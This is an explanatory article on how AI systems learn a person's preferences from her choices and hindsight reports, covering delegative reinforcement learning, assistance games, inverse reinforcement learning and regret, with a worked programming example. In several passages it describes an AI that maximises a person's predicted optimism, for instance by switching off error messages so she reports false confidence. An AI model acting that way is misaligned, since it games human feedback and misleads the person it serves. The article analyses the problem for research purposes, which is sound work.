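# Learning a Person's Preferences from Their Choices and Hindsight Judgements, and When an AI Should Act on Better Predictions

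## When an AI can act for a person or let the person act

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine can learn what a person wants. People find it hard to state their wishes in full, so researchers infer them mainly from what people choose and how they judge those choices after seeing the results. An AI that watches one person for long enough may learn to predict both, so it may foresee, before she acts, that she will regret her choice. Even good predictions of this kind do not settle whether the AI should act for her, because what she will think later can differ from what is good for her.

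Theorists study the problem in a simplified setting where a person and an AI work on one task and share one set of controls, such as a computer keyboard. At each step the AI decides whether to choose the next action itself or let the person choose. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), calls the second option delegation, although the word usually describes people handing tasks to machines. Kosoy's papers call the person who then makes the choice the advisor.

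When an AI and a person share controls, the AI can do whatever the person can, with the same effect. So when it watches her press a key, it learns about an action it could take itself. By contrast, a kitchen robot without hands cannot copy the hand movements of the cook it works beside, and the two may be moving at the same time.

### How the loop runs

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) formalizes delegation as an extra action, ⊥, that the AI can choose. If the AI picks ⊥, the advisor picks an action b, the world changes exactly as if the AI had picked b, and the AI sees both b and the resulting state. Kosoy's later work adds a second source of information, the person's running assessment of how the task is going.

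At first the AI knows little about the person and almost always lets her act. It records each situation and what she does. A little later, when she has seen some of the consequences, she says how likely the task now looks to succeed, and the AI stores her judgement with the action. With enough of these records, it can forecast how likely she is to take each action in a new situation if it lets her choose, and how likely success will look to her after each one. Soon after either of them acts, the AI can check its forecasts for that action against what happened and correct them. It then decides who acts next, and the process repeats.

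An AI that lets a person act has to accept whatever she chooses, including her mistakes. But if it acts for her, it does not find out what she would have done, so it stops learning about her in the situations it has taken over.

### An example with four actions

Suppose a person is writing a program that has to pass a review on Friday, and she has four options. She can fix each fault as it turns up, as she usually does. She can write tests first, which works better but which she seldom does. She can switch off the error messages, so that the program appears to work and she grows confident while unseen faults accumulate. Or she can delete the only copy of the program.

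| Action | How often she takes it | True chance of success afterwards | What she will then report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: fix faults as they turn up | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Underused: write tests first | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Distorting: switch off the error messages | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| Irreversible: delete the only copy | 0% | 0% | no record, since she never does it |

The numbers are invented. If the AI leaves this decision to her, her overall chance of success is 0.79 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 53.7%.

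A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and "the person's policy" means what she would do unaided. The table shows her policy for a single situation, as how often she takes each action. Her full policy would need a column like this one for every situation she might meet.

Reward measures how good a moment or an outcome is in itself. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on. Writing tests is dull, so its reward is low, but the value of the situation afterwards is high because the program is in better shape. In tasks with many steps, researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 now. The example doesn't need discounting. If passing the review has a reward of 1 and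 failing has a reward of 0, the value of a situation is the chance of success from there.

The value of a situation also depends on who acts from then on. The chances in the table assume that she acts alone after this one decision. Kosoy's 2019 paper instead defines value as what the best possible policy could still achieve, which can be much more than she would achieve herself.

Beliefs are the probabilities that a person or an AI assigns to the consequences of actions. The true chances in the table are facts about the invented world, and her beliefs may differ from them. Perhaps she thinks tests hardly help, which would explain why she writes them only one time in five.

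A hindsight judgement is her evaluation of an action after she has seen at least some of its consequences. In the example, this is a report, made at a given time, of the probability that the task will succeed if she carries on alone. In Kosoy's 2021 version, she gives a fuller report that spreads the chances of success and of failure over future dates. She is calibrated if her 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Someone who cannot tell a promising project from a doomed one is still calibrated if she reports 53.7% before every project of this sort and passes the review in 53.7% of them. Once she has switched off the error messages, she is no longer calibrated, because she reports 95% when the true probability is 20%.

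That row is why the last step of the loop needs care. An AI that always took the action with the highest predicted report would switch off the error messages.

### Inferring what a person wants from what she does

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for a policy that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the programmer's behaviour were optimal, meaning she always did what was best for her, the AI could infer her goals from her habits. But her choices reflect what she believes about tests as well as what she wants on Friday. A method that assumed her most common action was her best would conclude from the table that she gains most by fixing faults as they turn up, and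 it would be wrong by 20 percentage points.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of making coffee to show two faults in learning a person's reward function and then acting on it, even when the person is perfectly competent. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself. Setting the robot's objective to be the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, fixes this. The second fault is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because she never shows where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long, and a robot that only watches doesn't ask her about them.

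Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and narrows it by watching what the human does.

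Their worked example concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though the robot did not exist, she makes two staples. The robot takes this as a sign that she wants staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she immediately gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot, although the rules don't include teaching. An action in such a game is therefore partly a message, and the robot can misread it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a version in which the robot sees the human's move before making its own. How far that move should shift the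 robot's beliefs depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

For years researchers solved only toy assistance games, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved the idea, which it traces to Fern and colleagues (2014) as well as the 2016 paper, to the block-building video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures to build. A simulated human working alone placed or broke 245 blocks on average. An assistant modelled on autocomplete, which acted only when it was confident of the human's next action, reduced this to 240. An assistant that estimated the goal and planned towards it reduced it to 179. Real participants rated helpfulness out of 5, giving the planning assistant an average of 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human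 4.0. So in this game predicting the person's next move helped little by itself, and most of the help came from working out what she was trying to build. Training was easier than it would be for most tasks outside a game, because every goal was a fixed blueprint against which the training program could score each block.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when such a game is repeated. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper measures success by regret, a technical term for the gap between what the two players earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ policy pairs, about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan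 and colleagues nevertheless give efficient algorithms that earn, in the long run, at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

In that model, the assistant learns only the reward of what the pair did, not of what they might have done. An AI deciding whether to act for a person is in the same position if it receives only her later judgement of the action she took. The model's guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which is a lot to expect of a programmer working to a deadline.

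### From delegated choices to reported prospects

The person has less to do in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), where she only chooses an action when the AI calls on her. Kosoy credits the idea of a learner that does this to a 1997 study by Clouse, who called it "ask for help". Kosoy treated the setting as a special case of the assistance game and proved how well the AI can do in it. The AI doesn't know how the world works or what the reward is, but the person, called the advisor, knows both. The post also covers an advisor who has only beliefs about how the world works. The AI's performance then approaches the best possible given those beliefs, which Kosoy thought was arguably the most anyone could expect.

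The proof required the best action to be the one the advisor was most likely to take, which Kosoy acknowledged in October of the same year was a demanding condition. The programmer in the example doesn't meet it, because her best action has a probability of 20% and her usual one 79%. Kosoy's next setting, delegative reinforcement learning, relaxes the condition. The advisor must never fall into a trap (a loss from which no later action can recover) and must take a best action with at least some small probability. The 2019 paper proves that under these conditions an AI can come close to the best policy while delegating only occasionally. However, the result is less relevant to preference learning, since the AI now receives the reward itself and has no hidden wants to infer. The proof also covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and an AI that starts with a finite list of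 hypotheses, one of them true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, acknowledged in its announcement, *New paper* (2019), that many of the simplifying assumptions are unrealistic.

In March 2021 Kosoy made a new proposal that again uses the person's own judgement. It is based on what Kosoy called the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation, than leaving the person to act alone. The AI again can't see the reward, and has the person's policy and her reports instead. The proposal also no longer assumes that she never falls into a trap, but requires her to give a fair estimate of how likely she is to fail soon.

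Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, restated the proposal in plain language the same year, and the loop described above follows his account. At first the AI often delegates to the person. It learns what she tends to do and how she judges each action afterwards, and eventually predicts those judgements better than she does. Byrnes assumes without argument that the AI will reach this point. He also warns against the obvious next step, which is for the AI to gradually stop delegating and do whatever will leave her most optimistic.

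## What a person's choices reveal and what they leave open

An AI can estimate a person's policy from a record of what she did in each situation, and that policy is all it needs to predict her. To do better than she does, it also has to know what she was trying to achieve, and her choices alone don't determine that, however many it sees.

### Estimating a policy from a record

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a choice is to count how often the person has made it. If the programmer has met the same situation 100 times and wrote tests in 20 of them, the AI puts the probability of tests at 20%. The typical error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the AI needs 400 observations to halve it.

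A person's habits may also change while the AI watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a bound that still holds in this case. After n choices among k actions, with probability at least 1 − ε, the observed frequency of every action is within √(2 ln(2kn/ε)/n) of her average probability of choosing it over the period. For four actions and 95% confidence, this margin is about 15 percentage points after 1,000 choices and 5 after 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, and real errors will usually be much smaller.

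Rare actions are harder to learn about from observation. The programmer switches off the error messages 1% of the time, so there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 observations include no instance of it. She has never deleted the only copy of the program, but 300 observations without a deletion show, at 95% confidence, only that she deletes it less than about 1% of the time, which is not very reassuring when a deletion can't be undone.

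Counting also requires situations to recur, and programming situations seldom repeat exactly. The AI therefore fits a statistical model that pools situations it treats as similar and extrapolates to new ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their analysis to many situations, they give each one a weight that grows with how often the person has been in it. They argue that this is fair, since nobody can predict well without data. But it means the total error can be low even if predictions are very poor for situations she has never been in. An AI that acts for her can easily create such situations. If it writes tests for a month and then hands back control, she will have a thoroughly tested program, which may be unlike anything in the record.

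### How well past choices predict new ones

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares two ways of telling an AI what a person wants. The 267 participants each chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a sure sum and an 80% chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, while still able to see their choices. After that, they made 13 new, similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. For each participant, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, received only the first 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonus could depend on what either copy chose.

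The copy given her choices matched 74% of the new decisions, and the copy given her instructions matched 71%. A copy given no information about her matched 65%, so the 13 choices added nine points. Two choices were enough to do as well as the instructions, provided they came from the hard pairs. A standard economic model with an estimate of each person's attitude to risk did as well as the AI, at 75%. The copy given her choices was right 99% of the time when one lottery was clearly better, and 69% of the time on the hard pairs.

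The instructions did worse mainly because people wrote poor ones. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, a copy that followed them reached 73%. Participants also judged poorly which copy served them better. Among those for whom the two copies differed, 56% handed their decisions to the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models differed in how often they followed a person's instructions when these conflicted with her choices. Given both kinds of information, Claude did so in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

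The score in this experiment measures agreement with what people chose, whether or not they chose well. The lotteries included pairs on which people often choose inconsistently. For example, someone may prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, anyone who chooses the smaller sum in one pair should choose it in the other. An AI that predicts both choices gets full marks, but its predictions don't show which choice, if either, was a mistake.

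### Separating what she wants from how she chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this problem in general form. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, bias and ignorance. The AI sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Even if it knows that policy and how the world works perfectly, so that it has nothing more to learn by watching her, it can't recover R.

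For simplicity, we can assume that the programmer always fixes faults as they turn up. One reading gives that action a reward of 1 and the other three actions 0, and pairs this reward with a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, fixing faults has a reward of −1, the others still have 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Both pairs predict her choices perfectly, although the second describes someone who always does the thing she least wants. Here are both readings with two others that fit her choices equally well.

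| Reading of the programmer | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI pursuing that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To fix faults as they turn up | Takes the action with the highest reward | Fix faults as they turn up |
| Fully anti-rational | To do anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Anything else, including deleting the only copy |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Fixes faults whatever the rewards are | No reason to prefer any action |
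| Mistaken | To pass the review | Underrates what tests would do | Write tests |

If the AI only has to predict her, it can use any of these readings. Which reading it uses matters once it tries to improve on what she does. Even the fully rational reading is of little use for that, because the AI would only copy her.

The ambiguity also remains when her behaviour varies. Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they take better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action a is then proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking it and β measures how reliably she picks the better options. If β and every Q change sign, their product stays the same, and so does every probability.

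Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling all rewards is harmless because it doesn't change what the programmer should do. Some other uncertainties disappear if the AI watches an optimal person in enough different environments. But new environments don't help the AI tell the programmer from her mirror image, because the two behave the same way in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy the AI adopts, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is at least half the largest possible.

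Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, would probably not pick out the mistaken reading, even if it were true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any program that produces a correct pair can also produce her policy, with a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the rational, anti-rational or indifferent reading, which puts all three close to the minimum length. A program for the mistaken reading also has to specify what she gets wrong, when and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. A full account of someone's planner would have to include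 why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That last step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because anyone could invent one in which the sensible reading is a single symbol. A simplicity rule might slightly favour the sensible reading over its mirror image, which may take a few more symbols to write, but it would still favour the fully rational and indifferent readings over both.

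People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They think an AI needs some of them too, preferably as few as possible.

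### Exchanging probability for utility

Assuming that the programmer is perfectly rational would not be enough to determine both her probabilities and her utilities (how much she cares about each outcome). An observer could explain the same preferences by giving an outcome a lower probability and a higher utility, or the reverse.

Suppose she is indifferent between rewriting a module and leaving it alone, which she values at 0. She might give the rewrite a 50% chance of working and value success at +1 and failure at −1, so the rewrite is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Or she might give it a 25% chance and value success at +2 and failure at −2/3, so it is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.

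If an AI can predict the outcome better than she can, it matters which description is right. Suppose the AI knows that the rewrite has a 40% chance of working and combines this probability with her utilities. Under the first description, the rewrite is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the AI should leave the module alone. Under the second, the rewrite is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, so the AI should go ahead.

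The exchange works for all her preferences at once in a theory of rational choice that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) gave the theory its mathematical foundations, including a theorem on how far preferences determine probabilities and utilities. In Jeffrey's theory, a person ranks events, such as "I rewrite the module and it works", and her own actions count as events. Each event has a probability P and an expected value V.

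In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski explains the exchange geometrically, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. He plots each event as an arrow with coordinates P and Q, where P is the event's probability, V is its value, and Q = P × V (this Q is unrelated to the action values above). The event's value is therefore the slope of its arrow, Q/P. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. Stretching, slanting or rotating the whole picture keeps these sums correct. If the picture isn't mirrored and every probability stays positive, the steeper of any two arrows stays the steeper, so the person ranks all events as before.

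In the module example, the new probability is P − Q/2 and Q stays the same. Each value V becomes V/(1 − V/2), so +1 becomes +2, −1 becomes −2/3, and 0 stays 0. The new values keep the same order as the old ones. Probabilities must stay positive, which limits how far such an exchange can go. If her values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, this kind of exchange would be impossible.

Other theories of rational choice rule out the exchange with stronger axioms. In Savage's theory, for instance, a person can bet on any event for a prize that is worth the same to her whatever happens. If the AI could watch the programmer bet on the rewrite for such a prize, it could tell whether the programmer's probability was 50% or 25%. Demski regards such axioms as cheating. Few people make such bets at work, so an AI that only watches will seldom see one.

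Joyce (1999) calls it wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws about preference. If beliefs are more than a summary of choices, the AI can look for separate evidence of them. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* shows that, under suitable conditions on a person's preferences and on her judgements of which events she is more confident about, only one probability function fits both. The programmer's reports therefore give the AI evidence about her beliefs that her choices don't provide. Demski's proposal of policy alignment, by contrast, uses her beliefs and values together to judge what the AI should do.

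### Modelling her mistakes

The most direct reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to write down the mistakes people make and let the AI infer which ones explain a person's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for plans people later abandon. One example it mentions is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values, although her regret would be a clue.

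Their model of abandoned plans is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she can have $100 immediately or $110 the next day, which is now worth only $55 to her, so she abandons the plan and takes the $100.

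Evans and colleagues apply this to people looking for lunch on a small map. Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. She can't have planned to eat doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices were very noisy or she was naive, meaning that she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. She may have the same weakness and know it, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

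The algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, calculates how likely the observed path would be under each, and updates the probability of each combination. In one test, a person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long way round. The algorithm infers a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for inconsistent plans infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as random error.

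The researchers then asked people to make the same inferences. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, they rated temptation and its avoidance highest. Others wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the model's top three. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is compatible with an even split. The experiments test only whether the algorithm agrees with human observers. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, those observers make normative assumptions of their own, and an algorithm with the same assumptions built in can agree with them.

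The method also depends on its list of possible mistakes including the ones the person actually makes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the task would take, as people often do. But an algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues would not want an AI to act on that inference by deleting the draft so that the student could write it again.

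### Learning her mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since the mirror-image planner is just as consistent, so they tried adding one of two other assumptions. In one version, the AI already knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns her planner from those and applies it to the rest. In the other, it assumes she is close to optimal, so the network starts as an imitation of an optimal planner and then adjusts to fit what she does.

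The researchers used simulated people because they needed to know the true rewards. These people moved around small mazes and were either optimal or had one of five biases, such as overconfidence or seeing only nearby rewards. Each of these six types also had a version that made random errors, for 12 in all. The researchers then measured how much true reward an AI could earn by pursuing the rewards it had inferred.

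| How the AI modelled the planner | Share of possible reward earned, average over 12 simulated people | Accuracy in predicting the optimal person in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

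The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument experimentally. The AI that assumed nothing about the person's rationality predicted her best but learned almost nothing about what she wanted. It earned the same 2.6% whichever simulated person it had watched, so the rewards it inferred were apparently unrelated to any of them.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but neural networks plan only approximately, and the errors this introduced outweighed the gain from learning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a mixture of learning and knowledge of human biases. Better networks might change that conclusion, but AI systems would still need to assume something about the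 person's rationality.

In a later interview on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast, Shah was more sympathetic to the simple Boltzmann model. It gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one, which he thought were the important requirements. But he said that if a person makes the same mistake every time, the model can explain it only as an improbable run of bad luck or as something she wanted.

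### Preferences that show in uncertain decisions

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) narrows the problem to yes-or-no decisions, where the only unknown is how a person weighs one kind of error against the other. This is called inverse decision theory. In the paper's example, an emergency-room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1.

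If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good whenever q is at least c. To learn c, the AI therefore only has to find the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who starts at 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The AI learns c from borderline cases, because every doctor treats an obvious heart attack and sends an obviously healthy patient home, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of observations will reveal c if the right decision is always obvious. Otherwise, the AI needs about ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If patients' probabilities of having a heart attack are spread evenly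 between 0 and 1, p is 1 and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The method also works for some imperfect doctors. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the AI knows this, it can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. If the AI doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring, the method requires further technical conditions and many more decisions, with the number growing with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

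To avoid the earlier ambiguities, Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die but is bad at achieving it. They also assume that the doctor minimizes expected cost and that both the doctor and the AI know the true probabilities. Suppose the doctor instead thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, and treats patients whose risk seems to be at least 20%. The AI sees treatment start at a true risk of 10% and infers that c is 0.1 when it is 0.2, again mistaking an error in the doctor's beliefs for a preference.

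But a person's errors can be informative if the AI knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an AI that knows she is an optimist learns which one is larger.

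Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a related conclusion about people who are still learning what is good for them. If the AI knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best action eventually falls to zero, it can learn which action is best for her but not how the alternatives compare. She might take the same action every time, whether the others are worthless to her or just as good. The AI can still do nearly as well as she does by repeating her previous choice.

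A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more, because the worse an action seems to her, the less often she takes it. If the AI knows β, it can use logarithms to turn the frequencies of her actions into differences in value. With β = 1, the original programmer, who fixes faults 79% of the time and writes tests 20%, would value fixing faults above writing tests by ln(79/20), or about 1.4. The AI can't use this method to work out how she values deletion, because it needs to have observed every action at least once.

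It would also be wrong about the tests, which are the better choice. The guarantee requires her own estimates to approach the truth over time, as they might if she noticed how much better things go when she writes tests. If she never notices, her choices will keep misleading the AI, and it will need other evidence, such as her judgement of each choice after she sees the result.

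## Learning from how the person judges an action afterwards

An AI can't learn from choices alone that the programmer underrates tests. It might learn this from her judgement after she has written some, because by then she has seen what they did for the program. In Kosoy's 2021 proposal, the AI receives these judgements as regular reports of her chance of success. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) gives an example of what the AI can learn from them. If a person tends to say, shortly after taking "action 17", that success looks much more likely than before, she should probably take action 17 more often. A short calculation shows when this inference is sound.

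### What a change in her reports measures

Let V(s) be the true probability of success from situation s if the programmer carries on alone. Let Q(s, a) be the probability if she takes action a now and then carries on alone. She takes each action with probability π(a|s), so V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) weighted by her policy:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it leaves her prospects than her policy does on average. Her advantages, weighted by how often she takes each action, therefore add up to zero.

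The AI sees only her reports, one before she acts and one afterwards, and not these quantities themselves. If she is calibrated both times, the average of each set of reports equals the share of tasks that succeed. Both sets cover the same tasks, so the average change from the earlier report to the later one is zero. If she could expect her next hour of work to raise her report by five points, she should have added them already. The average change is zero only while she is the one acting. If the AI takes some of the actions and chooses better than she would, her reports should rise.

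To learn about one action, the AI collects the occasions on which she took it in a given situation and averages the change in her reports. If the earlier reports average V(s) and the later ones average Q(s, a), the average change is the action's advantage. Her later reports therefore have to be right on average after each action considered separately, which calibration over all her reports together doesn't guarantee. Someone who reports 53.7% before and after everything she does may be calibrated, but her reports never change, so the AI would conclude that every action has an advantage of zero.

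In the four-action example, her overall chance of success is 53.7%. The table adds invented figures for what she expects of each action before she takes it.

| Action | How often she takes it | Her forecast before acting | Her report afterwards | Change from 53.7% | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix faults as they turn up | 79% | 56% | 50% | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Write tests first | 20% | 46% | 70% | +16.3 | +16.3 |
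| Switch off the error messages | 1% | 26% | 95% | +41.3 | −33.7 |
| Delete the only copy | 0% | 0% | no record | no record | −53.7 |
| Average under her policy | | 53.7% | 54.45% | +0.75 | 0 |

Her forecasts average 53.7%, which is exactly right, so she is calibrated about the task as a whole. But she expects fixing faults to work better than writing tests, and it works 20 points worse. Her errors cancel because she slightly overrates fixing faults, which she does most of the time, and greatly underrates writing tests, which she does occasionally. The AI can find this mistake without knowing anything about programming, by remembering what she said after each action and comparing the averages for each kind of action, which she may never have done herself. If it then wrote the tests for her and handed back control, her chance of success would be 70%.

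The same method fails for the error messages. Before she switches them off, she expects a 26% chance of success, close to the true 20%. Afterwards she reports 95%, so her foresight is much more accurate than her hindsight. The changes in her reports therefore average +0.75 points instead of zero, and an AI that checks the average could notice that something is wrong. It would need about 570 decisions before the average was two standard errors above zero, even if her reports had no other noise.

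The surplus also doesn't show which action caused it. A programmer who became 0.75 points more hopeful after everything she did would produce the same average. Subtracting the average change from each action's figure easily removes this general drift. A constant error cancels out without correction, since someone who always reports ten points too high does so both before and after she acts. But subtracting 0.75 from the figure for the error messages leaves +40.55, which is still the highest in the table and about 74 points too high.

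The average can't be used to learn the advantage of deletion. She never chooses deletion, so it has a weight of zero, and its advantage could have any value without changing the sum.

### Regret as evidence of what she wants

The calculation assumes that she wants to pass the review. Her reports alone can't establish this, because reporting is also behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to all her behavior. The emotion of regret seems to be better evidence of her goals. If she wishes on Friday that she had written tests, most people would conclude that she wanted to pass and made a mistake.

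Armstrong has suggested that an AI could reason in the same way if it assumed that stated regret is accurate. Watching people can't confirm this normative assumption, because two accounts of a person that predict identical behaviour also predict the same expressions of regret. In his view, the assumption is part of the definition of what the person wants. A programmer could build it into the AI's starting probabilities or add it as an extra update whenever the AI hears someone express regret. The two are equivalent in principle, but the extra update may be much easier to compute.

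In Armstrong's example, someone has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and otherwise receives an iPhone. She says she is happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone. She may care about which gift she gets and also about what she says after each one, whether or not it's true. Armstrong considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational.

She didn't choose her gift, so without the assumption the AI learns nothing about which one she prefers. She might prefer the iPhone and enjoy claiming the opposite. The assumption rules out this and every other account on which she prefers the iPhone. It does not rule out the anti-rational planner. She might want the sword and also want to lie about it, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she tells the truth by mistake.

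In this remaining case, it can help to observe her when she can also influence which gift she gets. If she is happy with the sword, she looks rational if she had tried to get it and anti-rational if she had tried to avoid it. Someone could still propose a planner that is competent at obtaining swords and incompetent at lying, but that planner is more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations now counts against it, especially if the AI sees many variations of the test.

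The assumption also narrows down the four readings of the programmer who always fixes faults as they turn up. If she regrets doing so, she can't be indifferent. She also can't be fully rational with fixing faults as her goal, because she would then have got exactly what she wanted. She could still be fully anti-rational, always doing what she least wants. The AI can reject that reading if she regrets not writing tests but is glad she didn't delete the program, because deletion would have suited a fully anti-rational programmer just as well as tests.

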